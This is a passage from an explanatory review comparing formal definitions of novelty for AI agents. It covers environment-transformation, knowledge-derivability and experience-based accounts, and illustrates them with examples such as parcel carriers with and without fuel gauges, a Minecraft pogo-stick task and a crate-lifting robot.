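EPP(π, *s*, α, σ) ≠ EPP(π, *s*, α, σ<sub>M</sub>).

It is noticeable if it leads to different observations. From any starting state *s*, there must be some policy π and some set *T* of trajectories of equal length such that

P(*T* | π, *s*, α, σ<sub>M</sub>) > 1 − ε and P(*T* | π, *s*, α, σ) < ε,

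where ε is a small number. An agent that follows π will almost always go through one of the trajectories in *T* in the modified environment, and almost never in the original.

It is controllable if the agent can gain by changing its behavior. Where π\* is the best policy for the original environment, some other policy π′ must do better in the modified one:

EPP(π′, *s*, α, σ<sub>M</sub>) > EPP(π\*, *s*, α, σ<sub>M</sub>).

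The paper's formula has "at least as well" where its text has "better". Every transformation would satisfy the formula as written, because π\* always does at least as well as itself.

Suppose the parcel carriers gain points for each delivery and lose a little for each unit of fuel. The higher fuel use on red squares is relevant for all three, since a route over red squares now scores less. It is also controllable for all three if there are good routes around the red squares. It is noticeable for A and B, which can step on a red square and see the gauge drop by three. It isn't noticeable for C, which gets the same observations in both environments whatever policy it follows. If only deliveries counted, the change wouldn't be relevant for any of them, because they never run out of fuel.

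In CartPole, Boult and colleagues found that reasonable changes to gravity don't hurt an agent that acts optimally for ordinary gravity, even though it keeps using the old value to predict how the pole will move. A clumsier policy might well keep the pole up for more or less time than before, which would make the change relevant. But the change isn't controllable, because the policy that was optimal for ordinary gravity still does as well as any policy could.

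A change counts as relevant if at least one policy would score differently, even one that the agent would never adopt. The definition therefore doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves, but it also excludes fewer changes. For example, Dannenhauer and colleagues want to exclude a change in a distant region that the agent never reaches in practice. Their formula for relevance doesn't exclude it, because some policy or starting state does lead there, and the score may then differ.

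### Generating changes automatically

In earlier tests, people had designed the changes by hand. Dannenhauer and colleagues consider this a source of bias, so they wrote a program to generate changes. It works on environments written in PDDL+, a version of a standard notation for planning problems. A PDDL+ file lists the types of object in a domain, the facts that can hold, and the preconditions and effects of each action. The program can alter such a file in 24 ways, such as by adding an effect to an action, removing an event or changing a probability.

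Dannenhauer and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the number of new domains that a single alteration can produce from each of three domains in the 2018 International Planning Competition. The estimates are 1,570,323 for Data Network, 48,573 for Snake and 42,794 for Termes. They call these spaces of novelties, but some of the altered files don't meet their own definition. For instance, they point out that adding a new type of object changes nothing until some action or event involves it. The numbers grow very fast with further alterations. If a second alteration to Data Network offered about as many options as the first, there would be roughly 2.5 trillion ordered pairs of alterations.

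In their experiment, they searched for one-step changes to the transition function of Data Network, a problem about processing data and sending it between servers. They considered only one of the 24 kinds of alteration, adding an effect to an action or event, and only effects that fitted the existing parameters. They found 136 changes, less than one in ten thousand of the estimated space.

For each change, the researchers made ten problems and added facts to the starting state so that the altered action or event could happen immediately. A planner then produced two plans for each problem, one from the modified description of the domain and one from the original, and they ran both plans in the modified domain. If the plans' costs differed on any of the ten problems, they counted the change as relevant. They then repeated the comparison for the relevant changes on the competition's own problems,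 without the added facts.

The average cost in the unmodified domain was 647. Of the 136 changes, a few made the problems trivial, a good number made them easier, many had a small impact and a few made them slightly harder. None had zero impact, and Dannenhauer and colleagues conclude that all of them were relevant.

Part of this result follows from the filtering. The search kept only changes to the transition function, the ten problems gave each new effect ample opportunity to occur, and the final comparison covered only changes that had already passed. The results on the competition's problems are more informative, since nobody had arranged for the new effects to occur there. Every change still made some difference there on average, but this finding is modest because the researchers had built their ten problems from one of the competition's problem files.

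The experiment also didn't apply the formula for relevance, which compares one policy in two environments. It compared two plans in one environment. Suppose the fuel needed to cross each square in the parcel world rose from one unit to three. Every route would then use three times as much fuel, so the change would be relevant by the formula. But the routes that use the least fuel would stay the same, so a planner could produce the same plan from either description, and the change would then count as irrelevant under the experiment's test. Comparing a plan that allows for the change with one that doesn't is closer to testing controllability.

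Dannenhauer and colleagues say the experiment tests only relevance. They leave the other two filters for future work, and note that every change in their domains is noticeable because those domains are fully observable. The experiment included no learning agent, so it doesn't establish their broader claim that the program produces learnable changes.

### How much of the agent is left in

With the filters, novelty again depends a good deal on the agent, because noticeability depends on its sensors and controllability depends on what it can do. The new fuel price is therefore learnable for B but not for C, although both agents go from the same old environment to the same new one. Even without the filters, α is one of the three items in the triple. Strictly speaking, then, B and C never face the same novelty, only the same pair of environments, so the argument about comparing agents has to be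 about the pair.

The definition depends on something like the agent's body, but not on its past or beliefs. An engineer can check whether C has a fuel gauge without knowing anything C has learned. The definition also still allows comparisons between agents with the same sensors and actions.

Molineaux and colleagues drop the agent from their definition of a transformation, but their notation for environments can't describe what an agent can observe, so it can't express the loss of a fuel gauge or a robot's GPS signal. They call this a known failing. *Autoenv*, a later system for generating environments, does cover observations. It treats transitions, observations and rewards as parts of an environment that can be varied separately, and generates new environments for an average of $4.12 each.

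A deeper difficulty is that two environments can differ without either being the original in itself. In a test, the evaluators choose the original, and they would normally pick the environment in which the agents trained. Outside a test, the choice often depends on the agent's history. Langley's main example is an underwater vehicle, designed for use near the surface in a coastal area, that approaches a volcanic vent and finds upward currents and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries. The vent may have been there for thousands of years, and the ocean needn't have changed, because the vehicle moved. One can call the coast σ and the vent σ<sub>M</sub>, but the coast comes first only because somebody built the vehicle for it. For a vehicle that had always worked around vents, the order would be reversed.

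Molineaux and colleagues are also unclear about whether time matters. They describe their notion as novelty from the point of view of an environment's history, but also as a "time-independent difference between two environments". Suppose the people who run the parcel simulation restore the old fuel price after a week. The restoration is as much a novelty as the original change if novelty is just a difference, but it isn't one if history matters, because the simulation has had that price before.

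These problems matter little in a test, because the evaluators can state which environment is the original and use it for every agent. The comparison set is then the original environment rather than an agent's experience or knowledge.

### Is a list of changes a closed world?

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, object to any theory that works by constructing novelties, such as Langley's proposal. They argue that such a theory must be incomplete, because defining the possible worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them produces, by definition, a closed world. They prefer a function that evaluates whether a state is novel by comparing it with the agent's experience, however that state came about. They liken this to defining a shape by an equation, which allows one to check whether a point belongs to the shape without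 having a procedure for drawing it.

Dannenhauer and colleagues make a claim that could serve as a reply. They say that the space of transformations is too large to enumerate fully, so one can find novelty by sampling it. No human could realistically think of every change in that space, so a random sample may contain some that nobody anticipated.

This answers the objection if a world is closed when its designers have anticipated everything in it, because a large enough space isn't closed to them in that sense. But if a world is closed when its designers have fixed the vocabulary for describing it, even a very large space is closed. The whole numbers are enumerable too, although nobody could finish listing them. Like Boden's hedgehog sentence, the program's outputs may be new, but the rules always allowed them. The experiment doesn't test the sampling reply either, because the program exhaustively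 searched one small part of the space.

The objection applies to the list of 24 alterations, but not to the two-environment definition, because the modified environment σ<sub>M</sub> can be any environment in which the agent can act, including one that no alteration on the list produces. Boult and colleagues concede that a constructive model can be consistent with their own definition. Their alternative also requires somebody to choose in advance which features of the world to include, because their function takes its inputs from a space with a fixed number of dimensions. A change in any other feature won't register unless it affects one of those included.

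Some researchers accept the restriction openly. In *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, Clary (2023) studies only changes that can be written as replacing a value or set in a causal model of the original world, while noting that open-world learning in general permits any form of novelty. Langley (2022) complained that the phrase "open-world learning" had led some researchers to conclude that the problem must be unconstrained, which he considered unrealistic. An agent that has to learn quickly from limited experience needs some assumptions about what its new environment could be like, and with stronger assumptions it usually needs fewer examples.

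## Novelty as a gap in what an agent knows

An agent's assumptions about its environment are part of what it knows, and some researchers define novelty by what that knowledge leaves out. The idea is much older than SAIL-ON. Greiner and Genesereth (1983), in *What's New?*, complained that there were many papers on learning but no rigorous definition of what it means to be new. They saw incorporating new facts into an existing theory as central to learning and tried to define when a statement is a new fact about some concept.

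A theory in this sense is a set of statements together with everything that follows from them. Suppose a theory of the parcel world includes the rule that stepping onto any red square uses three units of fuel, and the fact that square 14 is red. Then the fact that stepping onto square 14 uses three units is not new, even if nobody has written it down, because it follows from those two statements. But the fact that square 15 is red would be new if nothing in the theory implied it.

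A new statement can give information about something it doesn't mention. "Square 15 is red" doesn't mention fuel, but anyone who adds it to the theory can work out how much fuel square 15 uses. Greiner and Genesereth call their definition semantic, meaning that it depends on what statements mean rather than how they are phrased.

Logicians write Θ ⊢ φ when one can derive the statement φ from the set of statements Θ, and Θ ⊬ φ when one can't. On this approach, φ can only be new if Θ ⊬ φ. Logicians still use the same condition to study abduction, the kind of reasoning that starts from a surprising fact and looks for a hypothesis to explain it. Eliano (2026), in *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation*, adapts a classification by Atocha Aliseda that separates two ways in which a fact φ can surprise someone with beliefs Θ:

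- φ is a novelty if Θ ⊬ φ and Θ ⊬ not-φ. The person's beliefs leave the matter open.
- φ is an anomaly if Θ ⊬ φ but Θ ⊢ not-φ. The person's beliefs imply that φ is false.

The three-unit fuel rule is an anomaly for parcel carrier B, which believes that every square uses one unit. It would be a novelty for a newcomer that has a fuel gauge but no idea how much fuel each square uses.

### What an agent can't derive

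Muhammad and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. They deny that novelty is a property of things in the world, since things don't come with labels saying that they are novel. Something is novel for an agent only if the agent can't recall experiencing it and can't derive it from its knowledge base. They distinguish four cases:

- The agent has experienced the thing and remembers it, so it isn't novel.
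- The agent has derived it without experiencing it, for instance by combining things it already knows. It won't be novel when it turns up.
- The agent could derive it if it kept going for long enough, but can't do so in practice. It is novel.
- The agent couldn't derive it with the cognitive abilities it has. It is novel.

Goel and colleagues turn this into a formula. Their agent stores facts and rules in first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects, their properties and their relations. It also stores knowledge in the weights of neural networks. If KB stands for everything it has stored, then a representation ν of some aspect of the environment is a novelty for the agent when

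KB ⊬ ν.

Once the agent adds ν to its knowledge base, ν is no longer novel. The formula covers both of Aliseda's categories because it requires only that the agent can't derive ν, whether or not the agent can derive the negation of ν.

Goel and colleagues' verbal definition also requires that the agent has not experienced the thing, but their formula has no term for experience. If somebody wipes A's memory, the fuel rule is novel to A under the formula but not under the verbal definition. Muhammad and colleagues avoid this conflict by treating "has not experienced" as "cannot recall".

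In *RAPid-Learn*, an intermediate paper from the same group, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) define novelty more narrowly, as a collection of entities, states and actions that has no overlap with those the agent knows, plus some unknown predicates (words for properties and relations). They also assume that the novelty makes an action in the agent's plan fail, so their definition would exclude an unexpected gift.

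### The supplier

Goel and colleagues illustrate their definition with a simulation based on Minecraft, where an agent has to make a pogo stick. The agent breaks trees into logs, crafts the logs into planks and sticks, mines diamonds, collects rubber from a tree with a tree tap, and assembles everything at a crafting table. A rival competes for the same resources. The agent knows everything about this world until an unfamiliar character called the supplier appears.

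The supplier could be essential, useful or irrelevant to the agent's task, so Goel and colleagues sort novelties by their effect on its plans. If KB ∪ {ν} is the agent's knowledge with ν added, their four types are:

- A novelty is prohibitive if no plan the agent can derive from KB completes the task, but some plan it can derive from KB ∪ {ν} does.
- It is obstructive if it causes one of the agent's actions to fail.
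- It is beneficial if KB ∪ {ν} yields a successful plan with fewer steps than any successful plan from KB.
- It is a nuisance if, for every successful plan from KB ∪ {ν}, KB already yields a successful plan that is no longer.

If the agent can get a necessary ingredient only from the supplier, the fact that the supplier provides it is a prohibitive novelty. The name is confusing, because the agent fails for lack of this information, ν, which would make the task possible. If the supplier hands over a finished pogo stick for free, the novelty is beneficial. If dealing with the supplier achieves nothing, the novelty is a nuisance.

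In a more complicated version, the supplier offers a pogo stick in exchange for all the ingredients the agent would normally use to make one. Trading is no quicker than crafting, so the offer is a nuisance and the agent can ignore it. If crafting then stops working, that failure is an obstructive novelty, and the agent can use what it learned about the supplier to make a new plan. For an agent that had not yet learned of the offer, the offer would now be a prohibitive novelty, even though the supplier's terms have not changed.

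Whether an obstructive novelty matters depends on the agent's plan. In one test, the evaluators added birch trees that yield no rubber. The basic agent did well when its planner happened to choose an oak and badly when it chose a birch. A version with an added learning component solved this by chopping down all the birches, so that the planner had to choose an oak.

The four types overlap more than one would expect from their names. The formulas for beneficial and nuisance novelties are exact opposites, so every novelty is one or the other. If an action that the agent never needs stops working, the change is both obstructive and a nuisance under the formulas, although Goel and colleagues write that nuisances don't obstruct. A prohibitive novelty also counts as beneficial under a literal reading of the formula, because there are no earlier successful plans that the new one must improve on.

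### The doctor, the patient and the mass spectrometer

Goel and colleagues think it is "easy to see" that novelty is relative to an agent. Their example is a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. The argument has five steps:

1. A mass spectrometer is novel to a diabetes patient who has never encountered one and can't derive any knowledge about it.
2. The same instrument isn't novel to the doctor who uses it to measure the patient's metabolites.
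3. If novelty were a property of the instrument itself, the instrument would be novel to both of them or to neither.
4. So novelty is not a property of the instrument itself.
5. So novelty is a relation between aspects of the environment and an agent's cognitive system.

The argument works as far as step 4, but step 5 doesn't follow. A euro coin is foreign in Japan but not in France, so being foreign is also relative, but to a country rather than to what anyone knows. The clinic example shows only that novelty depends on some comparison set. That is evidence against treating novelty as a property of objects, the view that Goel and colleagues mention, but not against Molineaux and colleagues, who treat it as a difference between two environments. If the clinic installed the instrument on Monday, Monday's clinic differs from Sunday's, and the doctor and the patient can agree about that.

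The doctor and the patient also differ in two ways, since the doctor has both used the instrument and learned about it. We can separate experience from knowledge by considering a cleaner who has dusted the instrument every day for a year without learning what it does, and a chemistry student who has studied the manual but never seen one. The instrument is novel only to the cleaner if novelty depends on knowledge, and only to the student if it depends on experience. Both uses of the word seem natural, so intuitions about such cases are unlikely to settle the definition.

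A better argument for comparing things with an agent's knowledge is that knowledge is what the agent has available when it acts. If A's memory is wiped, for example, it makes the same mistakes as B. Someone who wants to predict what an agent will do next should therefore ask what it can currently work out. This is a reason to use the definition for predicting behavior, but it doesn't show that the other definitions are mistaken.

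Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, leave the comparison set open. Informally, they call novelty "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". Formally, they take a set *X*<sub>t</sub> of everything known at time *t* and define a function that returns 1 if an event *x* belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't:

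**1**(*X*<sub>t</sub>, *x*) = 1 if *x* ∈ *X*<sub>t</sub>, and 0 if *x* ∉ *X*<sub>t</sub>.

The event is novel when the result is 0. The "other thing" can be the set of events a learning system knows or an evaluator's record of observations, so the same event can be novel relative to the system and known relative to the record.

Prijatelj and colleagues also ask how much one has to observe before one can tell that something is novel. Suppose the known set contains two strings of binary digits, 0101 and 0110, and a new string arrives one digit at a time. If the first digit is 1, it rules out both known strings, so the new string is novel. If the new string is 0111, the third digit rules out 0101, but 0110 isn't ruled out until the fourth. Whether something is novel remains undetermined until either it matches something known or everything known has been ruled out.

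### Degrees of novelty

All the definitions so far give a yes or no answer, but a mass spectrometer is probably less novel to a physicist who has never seen one than to a ten-year-old. Two graded measures are meant to capture this difference.

Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, measure novelty by how far an input is from an agent's training data. Their example is a robot that greets hotel guests by name and has to notice when it sees someone new. Let *h*(*x*) be the agent's internal representation of an input *x*. A function μ scores how far *h*(*x*) is from the training examples of each known class, in this case each known guest. The degree of novelty is the lowest of these scores, which is the score for the closest class. If it is at least some threshold γ, the input is novel and the agent can assign it to a new class.

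For example, if γ is 3 and a visitor scores 5 against John and 4 against Mary, the visitor is novel and the robot should ask for a name. If the score against Mary is 2, the robot will greet the visitor as Mary, even if it has never met the visitor before. The result depends on the robot's internal representation as well as its training data, so two robots trained on the same photographs could disagree about whether a visitor is novel.

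Being far from the training data is also not quite the same as being unknown. Liu and colleagues point out that a chief executive's salary is far from other employees' salaries, but isn't novel if the agent already knows it. They also suggest that one could score novelty by distance from the mean of a class. By that measure, the salary could count as novel even if it was in the training data.

Goel and colleagues use a similar measure for images, where it isn't clear what it would mean to derive an image. They train a neural network to compress and reconstruct images of the familiar world, and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of novelty. The developers set the error threshold using novelties they knew about, so that 95% of the flagged episodes contained a novelty. On novelties that an outside team had kept from them, this dropped to 85.1%, and the network also flagged about 30%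 of the normal episodes. The boundary between known and novel therefore depended on a threshold that the developers had fitted to other novelties.

Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, wrote with SAIL-ON funding and took a different approach, which is to measure how much an agent has to change its internal representation to cope. The ideal version uses Kolmogorov complexity. *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and *K*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that turns *y* into *x*. If *s* is the shortest program that performs the task well enough after the novelty, and *p* is the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations, the difficulty of generalizing is

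*K*(*s* | *p*) / *K*(*s*).

The formula's value is close to 0 if a small edit to the old program is enough and close to 1 if the old program hardly helps. Both programs are ideal, so the formula compares what an agent could have learned from its training with what it now needs. An actual agent may have learned much less.

No program can compute *K* in general, so Alspector proposes the representation edit distance as a practical substitute. It compares compressed versions of the agent's representation, such as a network of concepts and relations, before and after adaptation. One suggested calculation subtracts the compressed length before adaptation from the length after, then divides by the length after. If the compressed representation grows from 900 bits to 1,000, the distance is 0.1.

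This shortcut has a serious flaw, because two representations of the same length can have very different contents. To learn the new fuel rule, B mainly has to replace a one with a three. The compressed length would barely change, so the calculated distance would be about zero, even though B now has to plan different routes. A measure that counted the actual edits would do better, but it would still rate the fuel rule as a tiny novelty.

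The distance also depends on the task, and the same novelty can require a small edit for one task and a huge one for another. When the novel coronavirus appeared, people only needed to know that it was infectious to recommend quarantine and handwashing. Advice about masks required knowing that it spread through the air, and developing vaccines required knowing its molecular structure. Alspector presents the distance mainly as a measure of how difficult it is to adapt, and acknowledges that the framework still needs experimental tests.

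### Ignorance and novelty

One objection to this account is that not knowing something doesn't make it new. Everything the underwater vehicle can't derive about Langley's volcanic vent counts as novel to the vehicle, however old the vent is. Nearly everything is novel to an agent that starts with an empty knowledge base, even if nothing in its environment has changed for a century.

Muhammad and colleagues accept this consequence. They say a thing remains novel for as long as the agent fails to remember it or learn about it, even if an observer of the repeated encounters would expect the agent to know it by now. Their view is consistent, but it uses "novel" more broadly than people usually do. After dusting the mass spectrometer for a year, the cleaner would probably call it mysterious but not new.

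Requiring the agent to encounter something before it counts as novel would help a little, and *RAPid-Learn* already describes a novelty as a completely new encounter. The vent would then become novel only when the vehicle reached it, and facts about places the vehicle never visits wouldn't count. But the requirement wouldn't distinguish a change in the world from an old fact that the agent has just come across.

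That distinction often doesn't matter to the agent. If a tower is missing from a drone's map, the drone has to fly around it whether the builders put it up yesterday or the mapmaker overlooked it. But the two cases can call for different kinds of learning. When the world has changed, some of the agent's old observations no longer apply, so B should stop relying on fuel records from before the new rule. If the agent just didn't know something, its old observations are still good and it only has to add to them. If the definition treats the two cases alike, researchers need another term for the difference.

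Aliseda's distinction between novelties and anomalies helps only partly, because a belief can be false without the world having changed. Muhammad and colleagues tested this by giving their agent the false belief that a fence would appear around the crafting table as soon as it collected rubber. When no fence appeared, the agent reported a novelty and corrected its knowledge. It needed 96.0 steps on average over 50 trials, compared with 87.7 for an agent without the false belief. The researchers had created the novelty by editing the agent and had left the world unchanged.

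### Too many novelties

There are countless facts an agent can't derive, most of them trivial, such as how many leaves a tree has or exactly how the trees in the next room are arranged. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a single unknown object can bring many novelties with it, because its properties and relations to everything else may also be unknown. And if an agent can't derive ν, it can't derive "ν and two plus two is four" either, so one unknown fact produces endless formally distinct novelties.

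They reply that an agent with a task can ignore most of these novelties. It investigates when the task is in danger or when there are very strong cues in the environment, and otherwise continues making the pogo stick. This is sensible advice for building an agent, but the trivial facts remain novelties under the definition. An agent that investigates only when something goes wrong may also miss a supplier who gives away free pogo sticks, though their agent does spend a limited time investigating newcomers before it starts planning.

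Following Greiner and Genesereth's question, one can also cut the number down by asking only for new facts about a chosen concept, such as rubber. Another way is to count only new kinds of thing and leave out new particulars. Alspector does roughly this with the example of a live fish in a desert. The fish is a surprise because the context is unexpected, but it isn't inherently novel to an agent that has met fish before. By the formula of Goel and colleagues, though, it is a novelty if the agent can't derive that there is a fish in this desert.

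### Checking whether something is derivable

In first-order logic, some procedures will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but none of them always stops with the right answer when no derivation exists. An agent that searches for a derivation of ν can therefore discover that ν isn't novel, but in general it can't establish that ν is novel, because a longer search might find a derivation.

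Prijatelj and colleagues prove that if a program can list the members of a known set one by one, a test for membership will always finish when an item belongs to the set but may run forever when it doesn't. The test can guarantee an answer for novel items only if a program can also list everything outside the set. This hardly matters in a small simulation with a fixed list of objects, where a computer can check every case, but in an open world nobody can fix the list in advance.

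Anyone who knows the rules of chess could in principle derive every legal sequence of moves, so if only things an agent can't derive in principle were novel, no legal sequence could ever be novel to them. Muhammad and colleagues avoid this result by counting something as novel if the agent can't derive it in practice. This makes novelty depend on computing power, so giving an agent a faster processor can remove novelties without teaching it anything. That sounds strange, but it is a better result than the one for chess. The practical definition also requires someone to decide how long the agent may search, which adds another threshold.

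Contradictions are a further problem because any statement can be derived from them in classical logic, so nothing would be novel to an agent with inconsistent beliefs. The agent of Muhammad and colleagues deals with this by removing the smallest set of old beliefs that conflicts with a new observation. Eliano instead uses a paraconsistent logic, in which contradictory hypotheses don't imply every statement.

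### What an agent can't express

In the formula KB ⊬ ν, ν has to be a representation, either a sentence in the agent's formal language or something like an image. Goel and colleagues call what an agent can represent "a hard limit" on the novelties it can capture, and they set aside agents that could extend it. Parcel carrier C can't represent fuel, so it has no ν for the three-unit rule. Under this definition, the rule isn't a novelty for C, even though it is C's deepest gap in knowledge. An agent with a richer language faces more novelties because there are more things it can fail to derive.

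Goel and colleagues don't always keep to this restriction. They write that their agent can't handle "conceptual novelties" and can't sense novelties in sound, though their formula excludes both. The car ferry they used to introduce open worlds is itself a conceptual novelty, so their agent couldn't handle it.

The definition could let an outsider describe ν in a richer language, then ask whether the agent knows anything equivalent. C would then face a novelty, as most people would want to say. But novelty would no longer depend only on the agent, because the outsider's choice of language would determine which gaps count.

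Muhammad and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem when an outside team tested their agent on 180 scenarios. The agent never reported a novelty that wasn't there. It detected about 90 to 100% of new kinds of object, depending on the difficulty level, but only 64 to 68% of changes to the properties of familiar objects. In one scenario it missed, the evaluators had changed the material of the boundary walls, and the agent had no expectations about what the walls were made of. It could no more have derived the old material than the new one, so by its designers' own definition the walls were just as novel before the change, but the evaluators counted only the change as a novelty.

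### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The definition is easiest to apply when an agent has an explicit knowledge base that somebody can inspect. Large language models don't have one, and it is hard to say what they can derive. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, accept that novelty is relative to the agent and its task, but they start from what an agent does. They study language-model agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They take a successful run and look for assumptions it depended on. For example, the agent may have saved a file in a certain folder without checking that it was allowed to. They then make that folder read-only and leave the task unchanged.

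A change qualifies as a novelty only if the original solution stops working and the task is still solvable, which rules out many trivial novelties. Under this criterion, an agent also needn't believe the assumption its solution depends on. A language model surely has the information that folders can be read-only, but its strategy worked only because this folder was writable.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of tasks. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first set, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. However, they identified assumptions using only runs from GPT-5.5. Another model might have saved its file somewhere else, so the changes are novel relative to GPT-5.5's strategies, but not necessarily relative to those of the other six models.

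The researchers also ran a version in which the instructions stated what had changed but not what to do about it. This recovered a substantial fraction of the lost performance. Under the derivability definition, a change stops being novel once the agent knows about it, so any remaining loss must have another cause. One possible cause is that the altered tasks are harder, since an agent that knows the folder is read-only still has to restore access or find a way around it. The runs without disclosure are also hard to interpret, because the agents often encountered evidence of the change but failed to work out what it meant, so some of them didn't know a fact they had already been shown.

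## World, observation and agent novelty in one framework

Boult and colleagues build their framework around the fact that an agent can experience something without learning anything from it. They judge whether a situation is new by comparing it with everything that has happened to the agent so far, regardless of what the agent remembers or could derive. They separately define what is new in the world, what is new in the agent's sensor data, and what the agent itself treats as new.

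To illustrate the symbols, suppose a robot lifts crates off a conveyor belt. Each crate has a shade, from 0 for white to 100 for black, and a weight in kilograms. The robot has a camera that measures the shade, but it has no scales.

### From the world to the robot

A world state *w* is a list of numbers that describes the world. For the robot, a dark crate that weighs 5 kg is *w* = (60, 5). Boult and colleagues allow the list to include only what is relevant to the task, so somebody has to decide what goes on it.

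The perceptual operator *P* turns a world state into an observation, *x* = *P*(*w*). The robot's operator omits the weight, so *P*(60, 5) = 60. *P* covers the sensors and any processing before the data reach the agent. All of this, including the robot's camera, counts as external to the agent.

The agent has an internal state *s*. A state recognition function *f* takes the latest observation and *s*, and returns a new internal state and an action. Suppose our robot labels shades up to 40 as "pale" and grips those crates gently. It labels shades from 41 to 80 as "dark" and grips those crates firmly. It labels anything above 80 as "unknown", grips the crate firmly and messages the supervisor.

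Boult and colleagues use *N* for the set of internal states that mean the agent has judged the world to be novel. For the robot, *N* contains only "unknown". If *N* is empty, the agent cannot treat anything as new.

### The experience record

The last ingredient is a record of the agent's past, which Boult and colleagues call the experience tensor:

*E*<sub>t</sub> = {*w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>t</sub>}

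The record contains world states rather than observations. If the robot has lifted a 5 kg crate, the record includes the crate's weight even though the camera never measured it. Boult and colleagues stress that the record is external to the agent and "is not about what the agent 'remembers'".

The three-unit fuel price is therefore in parcel carrier A's record, with or without A's memory, but it is not in B's or C's on the night of the change. It makes no difference here whether any of the carriers could have derived the price, which is what matters to Goel and colleagues.

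The published paper compares the state at time *t* with *E*<sub>t−1</sub>, the record up to the previous moment. The preprint by Boult and colleagues instead uses *E*<sub>t</sub>, which already includes the current state. The closest match to the current state would then normally be that state itself, so nothing an agent was currently experiencing could be novel to it.

The published version fixes this, but it still makes novelty very short-lived. Once B has stepped on one three-unit square, the new price is in its record, and the next such square may not be novel even if B has learned nothing. Muhammad and colleagues would instead say that the price remains novel until B learns it.

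To count the whole period after a change as novel, an evaluator has to freeze the record at the moment of the change. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) does something like this when it applies the framework to software that reads handwritten pages. The agent's experience is its training set, plus some indirect information from the data used to tune it.

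### The three definitions

Two dissimilarity functions measure how different a pair of world states is for the purposes of a task. *D*<sub>w</sub> compares the states themselves. *D*<sub>o</sub> first passes them through the perceptual operator, so it compares how they appear to the agent's sensors. Each function returns a non-negative number and has its own threshold, δ<sub>w</sub> or δ<sub>o</sub>. The functions don't have to behave like ordinary distances. For example, the difference from one state to another may not equal the difference in the other direction.

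For an agent at time *t*, and with each minimum running over every state *w* in *E*<sub>t−1</sub>, the definitions are:

- A state *w*′ is a world novelty if min *D*<sub>w</sub>(*w*, *w*′) > δ<sub>w</sub>. Even the most similar state that the agent has met is too different from this one.
- A state *w*′ is an observation novelty if min *D*<sub>o</sub>(*w*, *w*′) > δ<sub>o</sub>. As it comes through the sensors, it is too different from every earlier state.
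- An observation *x* = *P*(*w*′) is an agent novelty if *f* puts the agent in one of the states in *N*, or can't match *x* to any internal state at all.

If an agent confidently matches something new to the wrong familiar state, there is no agent novelty. But a breakdown on an odd input may count as agent novelty, since Boult and colleagues mention a "crash" state as one possible result of an unexpected observation.

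The first two definitions can also cover changes in how often things happen. If nine crates in ten used to be pale and now only one in ten is, no individual crate is unusual. But if the world state includes these frequencies, the change can be a world novelty.

### How others have read "world novelty"

World novelty is defined for a particular agent at a particular time, although the name suggests something new for everyone. A 9 kg crate can be a world novelty for our robot but not for the robot at the next belt, which has lifted 9 kg crates for years. World novelty is therefore relative to an agent's history, but not to its knowledge.

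This middle position is easy to misread. Prijatelj and colleagues describe world novelty as "actual novelty that exists in an environment", although they also mention the role of the agent's history. *NovGrid* (2022), which presents a grid world for testing how agents respond to novelty, describes world novelty as changes in the objects and dynamics of the world outside the agent, along with changes in what the agent can do there. Someone who read only these summaries would probably equate world novelty with the difference between two environments.

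Dannenhauer and colleagues group the framework with definitions that are relative to an agent's experiences. Their objection about comparing agents with different pasts applies to it. But they say their own work differs from these definitions in avoiding any reference to an agent's *knowledge*, and world novelty doesn't refer to knowledge either. An evaluator can calculate world novelty from a log without examining the agent's internals.

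Goel and colleagues cite an earlier paper, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), for the view that novelty is a property of objects. That paper, *Learning and the Unknown*, surveys methods for recognition systems that receive inputs of unknown kinds. It argues that "uncertain is not unknown", since a system can assign high confidence to an unknown input. On this view, whether an input is unknown doesn't depend on how the system reacts, which may be why Goel and colleagues read the paper as they do. But being unknown still isn't a property of the object, because a class of objects can be unknown to one system and known to another. Goel and colleagues' reading also doesn't fit the later framework, where the same crate is a world novelty for one robot and not for its neighbor.

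### Four crates

Something can be novel in one of the three senses but not in another, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations. Suppose the robot has met only two kinds of crate, (20, 2) and (60, 5). The world dissimilarity is the difference in shade plus ten times the difference in weight, and the observation dissimilarity is just the difference in measured shade. Both thresholds are 15.

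| Crate (shade, weight) | Camera reading | Smallest *D*<sub>w</sub> | Smallest *D*<sub>o</sub> | Robot's label | Subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (95, 5) | 95 | 35 | 35 | unknown | unanimous |
| (60, 9) | 60 | 40 | 0 | dark | imperceptible and ignored |
| (20, 2), faulty camera | 95 | 0 | 35 | unknown | faux |
| (40, 2) | 40 | 20 | 20 | pale | ignored |

The nearly black crate is a unanimous novelty because it is new in the world, new in the camera's observations and new according to the robot.

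The heavy crate weighs 4 kg more than anything the robot has lifted, so it is a world novelty. But it looks exactly like the familiar dark crates. Boult and colleagues call a world novelty imperceptible when it isn't also an observation novelty. Parcel carrier C is in the same position, with a new fuel rule and no gauge.

In the third case, the crate is old and the camera is at fault. This is a faux novelty, a state that is an observation novelty or an agent novelty but not a world novelty. The medium-pale crate is an ignored novelty, meaning that the world or the observation is new but the agent doesn't treat it as new. The camera records a clearly different shade, but the robot labels it "pale" because its range for that label is too wide.

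With these labels, Boult and colleagues can answer two of the puzzles they began with. A change that hurts performance but can't be perceived is an imperceptible novelty, and a random sensor error in an unchanged world produces a faux novelty.

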